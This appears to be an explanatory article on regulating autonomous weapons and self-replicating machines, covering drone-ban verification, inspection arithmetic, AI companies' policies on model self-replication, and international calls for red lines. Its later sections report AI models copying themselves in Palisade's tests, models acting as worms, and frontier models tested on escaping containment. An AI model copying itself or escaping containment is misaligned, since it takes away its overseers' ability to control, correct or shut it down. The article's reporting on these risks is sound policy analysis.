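Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines this way. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left because they feel threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could set a standard for most of the world but would probably not bind the most important military powers.

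### The proposed ban on small weapons that target people

Russell and his allies want to ban small autonomous weapons that target people, because an attacker could buy huge numbers of them and hide them, which would be impossible with autonomous tanks. A ban would also close the legal factories, which Russell sees as the only likely source of large numbers of these weapons for armed groups. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also warned, before the November conference, that without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people.

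The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons of any size that target people, along with those that behave unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed limits since 2021 on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. The limit on scale comes closest to a rule about numbers. It would restrict how much a commander could attack in one operation, but not how many weapons he could own.

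The opposing states mostly argue that new law is unnecessary. The United States has said that the existing laws of war already apply, that non-binding guidance would be more useful, and that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Russia also says that existing law is enough. According to the Los Angeles Times, both countries also want more freedom to develop these weapons. The argument about precision addresses the worry that autonomous weapons will hit civilians by mistake, but not Russell's fear of deliberate massacres.

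China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle but defined them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper, it listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can expand its own abilities in ways people did not expect. Hardly any existing drone has all five, so a ban based on this definition would let China keep making almost everything it makes now. A self-copying machine that nobody could recall would come much closer to meeting the definition.

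Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. It might have been expected to oppose a ban strongly, since it is at war and autonomy would help its drones work despite jamming. It may have wanted a weaker protocol than Russell does.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors cannot tell from the outside how a drone chooses its targets. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval, and the owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. A ban on all armed drones below a certain weight would avoid this problem, because inspectors can weigh a drone. But it would also cover the piloted drones that Ukraine and Russia use by the million, which neither country is likely to give up.

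An alternative is to check attacks after they happen. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep sealed records of what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. They would also store a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone altered it. Investigators could then ask to see the records of a suspicious strike. This would let a government prove it had followed the rules, but a government could still deny that a secret attack was its own.

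If a government does open its stocks, the inspectors need to examine surprisingly few weapons. If a fraction f of the drones carry banned software, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the drones carry banned software, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the stock is 100,000 or ten million. Sampling works only if the inspectors can recognise the software and the owner has not hidden those drones elsewhere.

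Hidden drones still need parts. Ten million drones with four rotors each need 40 million motors, and shipments of that size would appear in the sellers' records. Civilian drones use the same motors, so inspectors would have to look for purchases that civilian sales could not explain. UN inspectors used this method in Iraq in the 1990s and found that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could need. Iraq later admitted that it had made biological weapons.

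Inspectors have also counted weapons at the factory gate. A 1987 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having land-based missiles of certain ranges. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This was practical because the missiles were big and few plants could make them. By contrast, hundreds of firms make Ukraine's drones, and a drone workshop can move to another building.

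A seed is harder still to find. If a government hides one seed in one of 10,000 possible buildings and inspectors visit 300 at random, they have a 3% chance of finding it. A vial of virus is also far less conspicuous than NASA's 100-ton lunar seed would be. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room, although an international agreement allowed only two laboratories in the world, both elsewhere, to hold the virus. So a government may not know about all the seeds on its own territory.

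The time available for catching a cheat depends on the doubling time, T. If a population may lawfully reach L units and would become dangerous at M, then inspectors must discover the growth, and someone must stop it, within

T × log₂(M/L)

The table takes a million units as the danger level.

| Doubling time | Time to a million from a permitted 1,000 | Time to a million from one hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
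| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| One day | 10 days | 20 days |
| One week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| One year | 10 years | 20 years |

If a treaty cut the permitted number of self-replicating machines from 1,000 to one, reaching a million would take only twice as long. A treaty could delay growth far more by keeping the doubling time long, for instance by making sure that a machine always needed chips from a plant that inspectors could watch. Robot industries that double once a year would be the easiest to monitor, since nobody could hide the new mines and power stations. But inspectors would still have to judge whether a factory that makes robots or cars was preparing to make weapons.

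An AI model can also be a small seed. The weights of the models in Palisade's tests would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist. Inspectors could more easily count AI chips, because a model needs hardware to run. But one of those models needed only a single chip to copy itself, so inspectors who looked only for large data centres would miss it.

### Self-replication in AI companies' policies

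Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy that lists the abilities for which a model needs stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues write that neither company still treats self-replication as one of these abilities, and the policies support this claim.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, listed early signs that a model could replicate by itself as one trigger for a set of safeguards called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards but not automatically require them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that replication at the levels it first considered did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

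Anthropic explained the change in the changelog, though a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that it had not. The explanation is brief and includes no evidence for the new belief.

The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no threshold for replication at all. It has four others:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
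- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- being able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, above all research on AI.

A model that could copy itself out of the company might also be capable of sabotage on that scale, but the policy does not require Anthropic to treat it as capable of that.

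The change matters less than it may seem, because Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, given the risk of chemical and biological weapons. These protections are mainly meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical analysis of the 2024 version, points out that the original policy also covered "containment", including stopping a model from copying itself out.

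OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, covered replication under "model autonomy", a risk category that could hold back a release. In April 2025 the company moved replication to a list of "research categories", which do not hold back releases. It said that abilities on this list could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria replication failed to meet. RepliBench, which appeared the same month, suggests that at least parts of replication could be measured.

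The framework can still cover some models that can replicate. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An AI worm would also need to break into computers, so safeguards against hacking should make it harder to use Astra as one. But Palisade's experiments show that a much smaller model can copy itself if its targets are easy enough to break into.

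OpenAI may change how it treats replication. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter containment. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape. If the containment holds, a model in training will be unable to send a copy of itself outside, however the framework classifies replication.

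Outsiders can check only part of this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the reviewers do not assess whether the results were safe. Either company can change its policy, and neither policy applies to other companies' open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, or to anyone who downloads them.

### Calls for a red line

Several international statements are stricter about replication than the companies are. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Russell and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on such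 limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said that AI systems able to replicate without human permission could pose severe risks, but they did not ban such replication. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its introduction mentions models that copy themselves. However, the act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military use.

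Taken literally, the Beijing statement forbids an ability that some freely available models already have. A narrower rule could ban letting a model copy itself without permission, but it would be hard to enforce against people who run models on their own computers. Governments could more easily require developers to test a model for replication before publishing its weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.
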